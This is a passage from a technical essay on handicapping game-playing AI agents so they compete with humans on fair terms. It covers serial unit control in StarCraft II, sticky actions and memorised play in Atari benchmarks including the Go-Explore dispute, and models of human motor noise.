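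OpenAI Five's style of play fits this account. It relied heavily on large group battles and moved heroes back and forth across the map much more often than people do. Human teams tend to give each hero an area and change the arrangement only occasionally, which reduces how much the players have to communicate. However, Berner and colleagues note that the training rewards probably influenced the style too, so it is only weak evidence about coordination.

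We can't tell from the wins how much coordination contributed, because the agents could also have been better individually. OpenAI could have tested this by teaming copies of OpenAI Five with copies of a second agent, which it trained from scratch and which beat OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The mixed team would have kept the strong individual play but lost some of the shared habits. If it did much worse than a team made only of copies of one agent, coordination between identical copies would be a large part of their strength.

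A cap on each player's actions would hardly affect this kind of coordination. Under AlphaStar's cap, five players could take 110 actions between them in five seconds, and a joint attack may need only one from each. A longer reaction delay wouldn't separate them either, because all five would be delayed equally and still respond together. A rule against parallel control would make no difference, since each copy already commands only one hero.

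A designer could weaken the coordination by giving each copy only what its own player would see on screen, so that teammates no longer notice everything at the same moment. The designer could also vary each copy's delay independently. If the delays had a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the first and last of five responses to the same event would be about 116 milliseconds apart on average. This would disrupt combinations that need exact timing, but the copies would still agree on who should do what.

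## How can an agent be made to control units one at a time?

A person with one mouse selects some units and gives them an order before turning to the others. A designer can impose this serial control on an agent by restricting how many orders it sends, where it sends them, how it selects units, or how quickly it switches from one unit to the next. An agent trained to win will look for any advantage that each restriction still allows.

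### One order per step

The weakest rule lets the agent give only one order each time it acts, so it can't give every soldier a different order on the same game update. The delay depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that acts on every update of StarCraft II can give 12 soldiers separate orders in just over half a second. In the 2017 learning environment, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues had their agents act once every eight updates, and at that pace 12 orders take 4.3 seconds.

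The rule also counts an order once, however many units it includes. Suppose five of 12 soldiers are badly hurt and scattered among the rest. With a raw interface, a single order pulls all five back to the same point. A person would have to click on each of them and then give the order, which makes six inputs. A single order doesn't work when the units need to go to different places, because it has only one target.

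### Orders only inside the camera view

A stricter game would accept orders only for units in the agent's camera view, so an agent fighting two battles would have to move its view between them. PySC2, DeepMind's toolkit for connecting programs to the game, can limit the data in its raw mode to the current view. But limiting what an agent sees doesn't limit which units it can command, and AlphaStar could order its own units anywhere.

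Even a strict camera rule hardly affects a single battle, since all the units are in view and the agent can still pick any of them from its list. Software can also move the camera as the rule requires, so that the agent never has to decide where to look. In *LLM-PySC2* (2024), an environment for language models, the model writes a command to build near a certain unit. The program turns this into a camera move followed by an on-screen build command, and finds a free spot for the building.

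### Boxes and control groups

The 2017 interface makes the agent select units much as people do. The agent receives a set of grids, each showing one property, such as unit type or health, across the screen. It selects units by giving either a point or two opposite corners of a rectangle. It can add to a selection, save it in one of ten control groups and recall it later. Its orders go to the units it has selected.

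*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes a raw order as combining up to three standard actions. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues preferred human-style control partly because commanding each unit separately would take a superhuman number of actions.

Drawing a box selects every unit inside it, so a player who wants only some of them has to click on those one by one. Liu shows that even this is difficult when Zerglings are so close together that they nearly overlap, or when a ground unit is hidden beneath an aircraft.

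An agent could still get round much of this. It can place the corners of a box exactly, and it could put each of its ten most valuable soldiers in a separate control group and recall any of them without looking for it. When a player selects several units, the game also displays an icon for each, so the agent again has a list from which it can pick a unit by number. It can draw a box around its whole army, read every soldier's health and pick out the weakest, even if another soldier is standing on top of it. A person can click on the same icons but has to find the right one first.

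### Splitting 12 Marines

Suppose 12 Marines, the basic infantry, have to split into four groups of three, and each group has to move to a different point. An agent using the raw interface needs four orders, wherever the Marines are standing.

With the 2017 interface, the number of actions depends on where the Marines stand. If each trio stands apart from the others, the agent draws a box around each of the four and gives it a move order, which takes eight actions. If the trios are too mixed for a box to separate them, the agent has to click on three Marines before each order, which takes 16. It can cut this to 14 by boxing all 12, sending them to the first point, and then redirecting nine of them in threes, although those nine briefly walk the wrong way.

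If the agent has already saved the trios as control groups, it needs eight actions again, two per trio. If the trios are in four distant places, each also needs a camera move. The table assumes that both agents act once every eight updates at the game's faster speed.

| Where the Marines are | 2017 interface | Raw interface |
|---|---|---|
| Trios apart, on one screen | 8 actions, 2.9 seconds | 4 actions, 1.4 seconds |
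| Trios mixed together | 14 actions, 5.0 seconds | 4 actions, 1.4 seconds |
| Trios saved as control groups | 8 actions, 2.9 seconds | 4 actions, 1.4 seconds |
| Trios in four distant places | 12 actions, 4.3 seconds | 4 actions, 1.4 seconds |

The fixed interval between actions matters as much as the boxes. Under a cap like AlphaStar's, which allows 22 actions in any five seconds, an agent able to act on every update could give the four raw orders on successive updates. The last trio would set off 0.13 seconds after the first, so they would appear to an opponent to leave together. If the agent spread its actions evenly instead, it could return to each trio every 0.9 seconds for as long as the fight lasted. It would still give one order at a time, but so regularly that the result would be close to parallel control. With the 2017 interface and its fixed interval, the agent would return to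 each trio every 2.9 seconds at best.

Both interfaces also let the agent queue orders. To send each of the four trios along a route of five points, an agent with the raw interface gives 20 orders, which AlphaStar's cap allows within five seconds. The Marines may then walk for a minute while the agent attends to something else. With the 2017 interface, the agent has to select each trio only once for its five orders. If the trios stand apart, the four routes take 24 actions, only a fifth more than with the raw interface. People queue orders too, but an agent can work out the positions and arrival times exactly. Queued orders are fixed before the enemy reacts, so they help more with a planned attack on several bases than with dodging.

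### A pointer that has to travel

In the 2017 interface, an agent can click in one corner of the screen and then in the opposite corner with its next action. A designer could instead give the agent a single pointer and make time pass while the pointer moves.

Fitts's law gives a rough estimate of the effect on the Marines. Suppose each trio fits in a box 100 pixels across, the pointer travels 400 pixels between a trio and a destination, and every click must land in a target 40 pixels wide. At a throughput of 4.3 bits a second, a person takes 0.8 seconds to reach the first corner of the box, 0.4 to drag to the second and 0.8 to reach the destination. Four trios take about eight seconds, nearly three times as long as with a pointer that jumps. A professional would be faster, but would still need more time to cover longer distances. Alternating between two fights then becomes slow, because the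 pointer has to travel each way.

Liu describes a similar extra effort in moving the camera. A player who clicks on the minimap to move the view has to move the mouse down to it and back, so some players prefer to scroll.

An agent with a slow pointer would rely on keys. It could recall control groups without moving the pointer, and leave the pointer where it expected to click next. If the designer limited only the pointer's speed in pixels per second, the agent could also use the minimap, where opposite ends of the battlefield are close together. An agent that clicks exactly would lose little by using such a small picture. The designer therefore has to make movements to smaller targets take longer, as they do for people.

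### A delay for every change of selection

The strictest rule extends the lockout for shifts of attention to every change of selection, even between adjacent units. With a delay of 0.4 seconds for each change and 0.2 seconds for each order, the agent needs 2.4 seconds to give one order to each of the four trios. The agent can't build up an allowance while idle, as it can under an action cap, because the delay follows every change.

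To avoid the delay, the agent might command the whole army together, or give one group a long queue of orders before turning to the next, as people do.

The harder problem is to define a change of selection. If the delay applies only when the new selection shares no unit with the old one, the agent can always avoid it by keeping one Marine from the old selection in the new one. If it applies to any difference, leaving one wounded soldier out of a group incurs the same delay as switching to another army. A delay for each newly selected unit would be worse still, because switching to an army of 40 would take 16 seconds, when a person can do it with one key.

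### Counting an order by the units it addresses

A designer could also keep the raw interface and change how the action cap counts orders. The simplest way is to count one action for each unit in an order. Splitting the Marines would then count as 12 actions. But sending 60 Zerglings to attack together would count as 60, while a person can do it by dragging one box and clicking once. This cap would give an agent reason to avoid large armies of cheap units even when they were the best choice.

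It would be better to count the clicks or boxes a person would need to select exactly those units, and add one for the order. Commanding the 60 Zerglings would count as two actions if they stood together, and commanding the five scattered wounded soldiers would count as six. Splitting the Marines would count as eight if the trios stood apart and 16 if they were mixed, the same as in the 2017 interface without the shortcut. The boxes would be counted even though the agent wouldn't have to learn to draw them.

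The software that enforced this cap would have to remember the current selection and up to ten saved groups, since a person could reuse those with little effort. Finding the smallest number of selection boxes for a large, mixed army could take a lot of computation, but a good estimate would be enough. The agent might learn to keep its groups apart so that its orders needed few boxes. People do the same, so there would be no need to prevent it.

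StarCraft II's own APM counter already weights actions to some extent, giving one point for a selection, two for an order with a target and none for a camera movement. Selecting a trio with a box and moving it therefore earns three points, and a single AlphaStar order also counted for up to three. Separate trios earn 12 points with either interface. For mixed trios, clicking on each Marine raises the total to 20 with the 2017 interface, but the raw orders still earn at most 12. The agent with the raw interface would therefore look slower by APM, although it had done the same work.

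### What screen-based selection costs

Counting selections is attractive partly because agents have trouble learning to make them. Liu compared the number of choices under raw and human-style controls in a small exercise, where the agent builds up an economy using a few types of command. A raw action combines one of four commands, one of 64 units and one of 65,536 map positions, which gives about 17 million possibilities. With human-style controls, the agent has to move the camera, click on a unit and then give the build command. Each step combines one of five commands with one of 65,536 positions, so there are about 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible three-step sequences, two billion times as many as with raw actions. The ratio exaggerates the difficulty, since many neighbouring positions work equally well. But the agent has to complete all three steps correctly before it gets any benefit, and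 a wrong selection spoils the order that follows.

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained agents with three network designs on short exercises, for 600 million steps per run. The table gives the average scores of the best design, a Grandmaster, and a DeepMind game tester who played at novice level.

| Exercise | Best agent | Tester | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Marine walks to a marker | 26 | 26 | 28 |
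| Two Marines collect scattered minerals | 104 | 133 | 177 |
| Nine Marines fight Roaches | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| Nine Marines fight Zerglings and Banelings | 96 | 729 | 727 |

The agents matched the tester when they had only one Marine. They fell behind with two, in an exercise where it helps to send the Marines in different directions. They did worst against Banelings, which explode and damage everything nearby, so the player needs to split the Marines up. This suggests that the agents had trouble selecting units separately. But the agents beat the tester in the Roach exercise, perhaps because concentrating the whole group's fire works fairly well against Roaches.

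In the full game, none of the agents ever beat the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful one avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings into the air, out of the enemy's reach.

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues played the game through the same kind of grids and found that a person could still select single Zerglings at 64 by 64 squares, so the coarse picture was probably not the main obstacle. However, the networks chose each part of an action independently, including the two corners of a selection box. If an agent had learned that either of two boxes would be useful, it might take one corner from each and select the wrong units. A better network could choose the second corner based on the first, so these scores don't show how well an agent could learn to use a box.

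Liu suggests teaching the skills in stages. At first, fixed rules would move the camera while the agent used computer vision methods to learn to find and click on units. The agent would then learn to move the camera itself. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) also chose the screen-based interface, with 27 layers for the main view, on the grounds that AlphaStar's raw interface gave it superhuman knowledge of its own units.

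### How recent agents select units

Several StarCraft II agents and test environments from 2025 and 2026 have no selection step. In *Two-Bridge*, one controller chooses an action for each of its five units at every step. One of its combat settings gives each unit 14 options, which makes 537,824 possible joint actions. In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a language model writes its orders as text that includes the units' identifiers and the target location.

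*AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave a vision-language model a screenshot of the battle, a text description, and a list of every unit's identifier, position and health. To attack, the model names one of its units and an enemy. To move, it names a unit and a square on a ten-by-ten grid. Unlike a human player, it never has to click on anything.

Other language models control the army only in broad terms. *Orak* (2025) offers 72 high-level commands, and *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) uses a similar list, which includes training a Stalker and building a Pylon. *DSGBench* (2025) likewise leaves out detailed unit control. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) includes general commands to attack and defend. Ordinary code has to turn these broad commands into actions for each unit, so a limit on the model's commands doesn't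 necessarily limit how many units the code controls at once.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches. A fast model called JEV chooses the actions, and GPT-6 sets longer-term plans. In full games, JEV picks one high-level command at a time, at most once a second, and local code carries it out. The system won all four of its games against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest. In those games it made about 54 decisions a minute, but two-thirds were to wait, so it gave 17 commands a minute. That is fewer than a human beginner gives, though a single command could send the whole army to attack.

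In separate battle tests, JEV chose an order for every living unit, working in concurrent batches. The system won only seven of 105 battles. Ma, Zhao and colleagues note that the units could not reserve a target, so several could waste their fire on the same dying enemy.

The game also stood still in these battles until JEV had chosen an order for every unit, and *Orak* pauses StarCraft II too while its models compute their next actions. A rule that made the agent choose its orders one after another would then hardly handicap it, because the enemy couldn't move while the agent chose them. The delay that puts people at a disadvantage when they control units one at a time exists only if the game keeps running.

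## What do sticky actions prevent, and do they make play more human?

Even with limits on looking, selecting and switching, each of an agent's inputs takes effect exactly when the agent chooses. In Atari games, some programs exploited this reliability to score well without reacting to the screen at all. To expose such memorised play, researchers introduced sticky actions, which make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of performing the new one. This also makes the agent slightly clumsy, in a way that may or may not resemble human clumsiness.

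### Scoring from memory

Most Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, which runs the original games on a software copy of the console. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that the console had no source of random numbers. In the ALE, a game always starts in the same state, and in almost all games the same inputs lead to the same result. An agent can therefore find a good sequence of inputs once and replay it for the same score every time.

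On the original console, games varied because people played them irregularly. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that programmers commonly had a game step through a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers, one per frame, beginning at the title screen. People took an unpredictable amount of time to start playing, so each game began at a different point in the sequence. Other games based their randomness on the player's actions. A program that starts on the same frame and presses the same buttons every time removes both sources of variation.

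Irpan (2018) describes a Ms. Pac-Man agent that saved its route whenever it completed a level and replayed that route whenever the level came up again. It scored a million points with the saved routes and about 25,000 without them. The human high score was 266,330.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues studied memorised play with a program called the Brute, which keeps a tree of all the games it has played. Each node is a history, the complete list of actions and screens since the start of a game. Each branch is an action the program has tried at that point.

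After every game, the Brute works back from the last action to the first and updates the value of each. If action *a* after history *h* earned *r* points and led to history *h*′, then

value(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max<sub>*b*</sub> value(*h*′, *b*)

where *b* stands for any action available after *h*′. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so the value of an action is the most points that the program already knows how to collect from there to the end of the game. It needs only one attempt at each action, because a second attempt would turn out the same.

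In the next game, the Brute replays the best sequence it knows. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, which starts a new branch. If the new branch leads to a higher score, it becomes part of the best sequence. Otherwise the Brute returns to the old one. The chance of a random action at a node falls as the Brute visits that node more often, so its experiments gradually shift from the opening to later parts of the game.

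This kind of play is open-loop, meaning the player doesn't adjust its actions to what happens. The Brute records the screens but uses them only to tell one history from another. If an enemy appears one pixel to the left of where it was before, the program treats the situation as completely new. Even so, in an earlier study that Machado and colleagues cite, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

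### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues proposed that on every frame, the ALE should ignore the agent's new action with a probability of 25% and repeat the action from the frame before. If the agent keeps sending the new action, the game has another chance to accept it on the next frame. With *ς* for the probability of a repeat, the chance that a new action takes effect exactly *k* frames late is

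*ς*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *ς*)

and the average delay is *ς*/(1 − *ς*) frames. The formula printed in the paper swaps *ς* and 1 − *ς*, which would make the average delay three frames, but the rule as the paper describes it gives a third of a frame. That is less than 6 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. Three-quarters of new actions take effect on time, and only one in 64 is more than two frames late.

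These small delays are enough to ruin a memorised sequence in which the input changes often. If a sequence lasts 20 frames, or a third of a second, and changes the input on every frame, the probability that the game carries it out exactly as planned is 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. But a repeat only matters when the agent meant to change its input. A 20-frame sequence with four changes is carried out as planned 32% of the time, and the rule has no effect on an agent that holds the joystick in one direction.

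The agent can also choose a new action while an old one is repeating. Machado and colleagues explain why this matters with Q*bert, a game in which the character hops around a pyramid and dies if it jumps off the edge. An agent that sees its character about to land on the edge can release the joystick, and the release will very probably take effect before the next hop. If the rule instead delayed each action by a random time, the earlier action would continue until the delay ran out, and the character would fall more often.

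### Frames and agent steps

Atari agents usually choose an action once every four or five frames, and the game holds that action in between. This is called frame skipping. Machado and colleagues used five frames, so their agents made 12 decisions a second. Their sticky-action rule applies separately to each of the five frames until the new action takes effect.

A program placed between the agent and the game can instead apply the rule once per agent step, so a repeat lasts the whole step. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the ALE's own setting for one set of Pong runs and a separate layer of code for another, both with a probability of 25%. The same probability can handicap an agent quite differently depending on where such a layer sits. The table assumes steps of four frames.

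| | Rule applied per frame | Rule applied per agent step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new action starts late | 25% | 25% |
| Average delay if the agent keeps choosing it | under 6 ms | 22 ms |
| Chance that the game never carries out a given choice | 0.4% | 25% |
| Chance that 20 changes in a row all start on time | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Chance that 20 changes in a row all have some effect | 92% | 0.3% |

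Both versions stop the Brute, since a one-frame delay is usually enough to produce a history it has not encountered. The choice of version matters more for an agent that responds to the screen, because applying the rule per frame shortens some of its actions by a few hundredths of a second, while applying it per step discards a quarter of its decisions.

### What the rule cost each program

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two learning programs, DQN and Sarsa, which choose actions from what is on the screen. Sarsa used a simpler learning method than DQN, with hand-designed descriptions of the screen. Each program practised for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play, with or without sticky actions. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games of practice.

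| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute had the best score in Asterix and about twice the score of either learner in Space Invaders. With them, it came last in every game, losing between 62% and all of its score. DQN lost at most 11% and improved slightly in two games.

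The Brute also practised with sticky actions, which lowered its scores in two ways. They disrupted the sequences it had found, and they made good sequences harder to find because the same history seldom came up twice. The experiment shows that this kind of search fails under sticky actions, but it doesn't measure how well a good memorised sequence would perform under them.

Machado and colleagues wanted a rule that wouldn't hinder agents that don't rely on determinism, and concluded that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That is roughly right for DQN, but Sarsa lost 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. With 24 runs in each condition, neither loss is likely to be due to chance. They also found that both learners scored worse in Breakout, Gopher and Pong than in earlier published results. In Breakout and Pong, the agent has to get a paddle to a moving ball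 in time, so it can lose a point by moving late even if it is watching the ball.

Sticky actions can also disable an agent that has memorised nothing. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) used Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player searches a dungeon for keys and treasure, to test agents that earn an internal reward for exploring. When the game had sticky actions and the internal reward was the only one, an existing agent called BYOL-Explore stopped making progress almost at once. A version designed to cope with randomness explored most of the rooms with or without sticky actions. A likely reason is that an agent rewarded for surprises can keep getting them from the random repeats without going anywhere new.

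### Other ways to add randomness

Hausknecht and Stone had tried a similar rule two years earlier. They compared two sets of neural networks evolved to play Atari games. One set had evolved in deterministic games and memorised sequences of actions. The other had evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames, and scored lower but tolerated more randomness. A good source of randomness would lower the memorising networks' scores without affecting the others.

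They tested three sources of randomness on 61 games. The first made the agent wait a random 0 to 499 frames before playing. This changed the memorising networks' score in every game except Pitfall, where they scored zero anyway, but it also greatly reduced the scores of the networks that had evolved with randomness. The second replaced the chosen action with a random one on some frames. Even at 0.5%, or about one frame every three seconds, it greatly reduced the memorising networks' scores. The third, which repeated the last action at random, reduced those scores just as much but had very little effect on the networks that had evolved with randomness.

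Hausknecht and Stone concluded that random repeats came closest to the ideal. The comparison somewhat favours repeats over random starts, because the tolerant networks had evolved with random disturbances to their actions but not with random starts. Networks evolved with random starts might have coped better with the wait. The result is still useful evidence that repeats disturb play less than random actions do, since the tolerant networks had evolved with random actions and not with repeats.

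Many researchers used a shorter wait of up to 30 frames. This leaves only 31 possible openings, and the game is deterministic after each one, so a program could memorise a sequence of actions for each. Machado and colleagues add that the wait makes no difference in Freeway. Other researchers started the agent at random points from games played by people. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but the researcher has to choose the starting points, and the scores are hard to compare. For example, an agent that starts late in a game of Pong can't score the usual maximum of 21 points.

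Random frame skips, in which each action lasts for a random number of frames, are most similar to sticky actions. But each new action takes effect immediately, so the agent keeps its perfect reaction time. It also can't respond to anything that happens before the action ends. In games such as StarCraft, unpredictable delays in the connection between agent and game can also discourage memorisation, but those delays are hard for other researchers to reproduce and disappear if the connection is fast enough.

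Hausknecht and Stone suggested that two-player games might be the best solution in the long run, because the opponent supplies the randomness. A StarCraft agent that plays against people already faces this variation, so it can memorise an opening but not the whole match.

### The dispute over Go-Explore

In November 2018, Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore, a program that first explored games with no randomness and then learned to cope with randomness. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) applied it to Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where points are so rare that most agents hardly score. The best earlier agent averaged 11,347 points at Montezuma's Revenge.

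In the first stage, Go-Explore builds an archive of the situations it has reached. It treats two screens as the same situation if they match when shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. It repeatedly picks a situation from the archive, reloads the game saved there and takes random actions, then stores any new situations and any better routes to old ones. Like the Brute, it ends up with sequences of inputs that work only if the game runs exactly the same way each time.

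In the second stage, a neural network learns to play from the screen, using these sequences as demonstrations. It starts near the end of a sequence and practises until it reaches the end often enough. Then it starts a little earlier, and repeats this until it is starting from the beginning of the game. The team tested the finished networks with a random wait of up to 30 frames but without sticky actions. The networks averaged 35,410 points at Montezuma's Revenge. When the archive also recorded game-specific facts, such as which room the character was in and how many keys it held, the average rose to 469,209.

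The Register (2018) reported critics' objection that the method worked because the game was deterministic. Irpan thought the comparison with the earlier record was unequal because that record came from a test with sticky actions, but he thought the team could easily fix this by retraining the networks. He was more concerned that the first stage relied on reloading saved games or replaying exact inputs, since many real problems allow neither.

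Irpan also doubted that randomness could always be left until after a program had found its plan. He imagined an archer with two targets, a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wider one worth 50. The archer should aim for the tiny one when there is no wind, but the wider one is better in a strong, unpredictable wind. A program that plans without wind will choose the tiny bullseye, and may then have to learn to hit it in wind that makes this impossible.

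The team tested the existing networks with sticky actions within days, then trained new ones with sticky actions in the second stage. The table gives the average scores.

| Game and archive | Random wait only | Sticky actions in the test only | Sticky actions in second stage and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, screens only | 35,410 | 19,540 | 33,836 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, game-specific facts | 469,209 | 72,543 | 281,264 |
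| Pitfall, game-specific facts | over 21,000 | 4,655 | 20,527 |

Networks trained without sticky actions lost 45% to 85% of their score when the rule was applied. So the rule can sharply lower the score of an agent that watches the screen if it has only learned to follow a narrow path. After training with the rule, the networks regained nearly all of the loss in two cases and about half in the third, and Lehman and colleagues thought further training would raise the scores a little more.

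These results answer the complaint about the unequal test. They also suggest that Irpan's archery problem was mild in these games. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *First return, then explore* that randomness may make some lucky sequences impossible to repeat reliably, but they found that this was not a major obstacle. Most delays under sticky actions last only a frame or two, so the randomness disturbed play only slightly.

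Researchers still disagreed about whether training should include randomness from the beginning. Lehman and colleagues argued that if a simulator can be made deterministic, an engineer who needs a reliable robot has no reason to care how it learned. They proposed separate benchmarks for agents that face randomness only in the test and for those that face it throughout. Toromanoff and colleagues, who published stricter test rules the following year, preferred the same conditions in training and testing because this is closer to realistic tasks.

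Ecoffet and colleagues then built a version of Go-Explore that never reloads a saved game and faces randomness throughout its training. It averaged 97,728 points at Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 at Pitfall. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had reached 11,618 at Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions throughout, although some of the improvement may come from the game-specific facts that Go-Explore used. The newest version that reloaded saved games averaged 1,731,645 and 102,571 on the two games. The version without reloading was still improving when training ended, so the gap might have narrowed, but returning exactly to any earlier moment was evidently a large advantage. People learning these games can't do that and have to play their way back to a difficult room each time, making mistakes on the way.

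### SABER and current practice

The stricter rules, called SABER, come from *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). They require sticky actions with a probability of 25% in both training and testing. The agent must choose from all 18 joystick actions, even those that do nothing in a given game, and must not receive a signal when it loses a life. Games have no practical time limit, but end if the agent goes five minutes without earning or losing points.

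SABER measures scores on a scale from random play, at 0%, to the human world record, at 100%. On this scale, Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median score of 4.20% under its original test conditions and 2.61% with sticky actions, all 18 joystick actions and no signal for lost lives. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that this fall is about as large as the difference between Rainbow and the much older DQN. But they changed all three conditions together, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from sticky actions. The comparison with people isn't quite even either, because the record holders' inputs weren't repeated at random.

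By 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues considered a random wait alone to be an outdated test. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers, but not all, used sticky actions. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) trained and tested agents on 57 games with the 25% rule, and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also used sticky actions for its main test on 57 games. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) used sticky actions with a 25% probability in some runs and turned them off in others. *STORI* (2025) treated sticky actions as one setting among many and modified four Atari games to compare different kinds of randomness.

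Agents with the same 25% sticky-action setting can also face very different limits on speed. The agents in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) had sticky actions and a random wait, but they also held each action for 16 frames, so they made fewer than four decisions a second. That restricts an agent much more than the average delay of a third of a frame that sticky actions add.

*AtariBench* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models play 20 Atari games, switches sticky actions off to remove randomness. Memorisation is less of a concern if a model hasn't practised the game in the test environment. *AtariBench* also pauses the game while the model chooses its actions, so the model faces neither random errors nor time pressure.

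### How human are the errors?

Sticky actions stop an agent from reproducing a long series of inputs to the exact frame, which people can't do either. People memorise sequences too, but their inputs vary slightly each time, so they have to watch the screen and correct themselves. With sticky actions, an agent has to do the same. It also can't rely on bugs that need a perfectly timed series of inputs, such as one in Q*bert that Machado and colleagues mention.

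The rule can also make an agent more cautious, for the same reason as in Irpan's archery example. If a jump succeeds only on one exact frame, an agent with sticky actions fails a quarter of the time, so a safer route may be better. But a margin of two or three frames is enough, because longer delays are rare.

In other respects, the errors that sticky actions cause are unlike a person's. They only delay inputs, while people also press too early or push the joystick the wrong way. The delays have a standard deviation of two-thirds of a frame, or 11 milliseconds. The average delay is less than a fortieth of a typical human reaction time, so an agent without a separate reaction delay would still respond far faster than any person.

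With sticky actions, the probability of an error stays the same however difficult the action is, so they don't reproduce the human trade-off between speed and accuracy. An agent faces the same 25% risk whether it has prepared a movement for a second or has just noticed an enemy, and whether its target is large or tiny. It can make fewer errors by changing its input less often, but it can't make any single change more reliable by taking more care. It also doesn't get tired or become less accurate when several things happen at once.

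Because the risk is constant, an agent can learn it and plan around it. In the earlier example of a fighting-game block with a three-frame window, an agent with sticky actions can send the input on the first frame and keep sending it. It then fails only if the game repeats the old action on all three frames.

| Player | One block | Six in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Person aiming for the middle of the window | 68% | 10% |
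| Agent sending the input on the middle frame | 94% | 68% |
| Agent sending the input on the first frame | 98% | 91% |

The agent in this example acts on every frame. With frame skipping, it could start only on certain frames and might miss the best one. That would result from the limit on its decisions, not from the sticky actions.

Raising the sticky-action probability could make the agent succeed as often as a person in this one situation, but the same setting would be wrong for easier and harder actions. A more human rule would need noise that varies with the movement.

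Sticky actions would do even less in StarCraft II. An Atari joystick is always in some position, so a repeat keeps the character moving in the old direction. In StarCraft II, a repeated order to attack the same enemy usually changes nothing, because the soldiers are already attacking it. A repeat would occasionally do harm, such as training an unwanted soldier, but otherwise the agent would just lose one action and have to send its new order again. Every order that got through would still go to exactly the right unit, so for an agent like AlphaStar, sticky actions would work much like a 25% lower action cap. Even halving AlphaStar's cap hardly changed its rating against other agents.

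## How can human motor noise be built into an agent's controls?

Motor noise is the random variation in where and when a movement lands. Human errors depend on the movement, unlike the errors that sticky actions cause. A designer can add motor noise to an agent's interface in several ways, from one random number per click to a simulated arm.

### Random error on each click

The simplest method shifts every click by a random amount. If the agent aims at point *g*, the click lands at

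*x* = *g* + *e*

where the interface draws *e* from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. The agent then misses small targets more often than large ones, as people do.

Isaksen, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Strategy and Dexterity for Puzzle Games*, measured *σ* in two games to simulate players with different levels of dexterity. In Puzzle Bobble, the player chooses an angle and fires coloured balls at others hanging from the top of the screen. Six people from the team's laboratory tried 64 shots each. The error in angle had a standard deviation of 0.0274 radians (1.6 degrees) for straight shots and three times that, 4.9 degrees, for shots that had to bounce off a wall first. The errors were close to normally distributed and the distance to the target made no significant difference, so a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation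 for each type of shot is a fair model for this game.

In a Tetris experiment, five students had to drop long pieces into a gap in a board eight columns wide. With 2.25 seconds per piece they made no errors, but with 0.67 seconds their placements had a standard deviation of 2.21 columns. The researchers therefore made their simulated players less accurate as the pieces fell faster.

### Error in the moment of a key press

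The same idea works for timing. If the agent means to press a key at time *t*, the press takes effect at *t* + *d*, where *d* is a random error with a standard deviation of *τ*. When the press has to fall within a window of length *w* centred on *t*, it succeeds with probability

*p* = 2Φ(*w*/2*τ*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In *Exploring Game Space Using Survival Analysis*, Isaksen, Gopstein and Nealen (2015) used timing error to estimate how hard variants of simple action games would be for people. In one of these games, Flappy Bird, the player taps to keep a bird flying through gaps between pipes. Their program works out when to tap, then shifts each tap by a random amount. A designer can change the game, run the program thousands of times and see how the scores change, without recruiting players.

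Isaksen and Nealen (2015), in *Comparing Player Skill, Game Variants, and Learning Rates Using Survival Analysis*, applied the method to an even simpler game. Boxes pass on a conveyor belt, and the player has to tap once while each box is underneath to pack it. One mistake ends the game. If each box leaves a window of 100 milliseconds, a player with a timing error of 20 milliseconds packs 99% of the boxes and averages about 80 before failing, while a player with an error of 60 milliseconds packs 60% and averages 1.5. In a version where the belt sped up after every box, the most likely score was about 25 for the first player and zero for the second.

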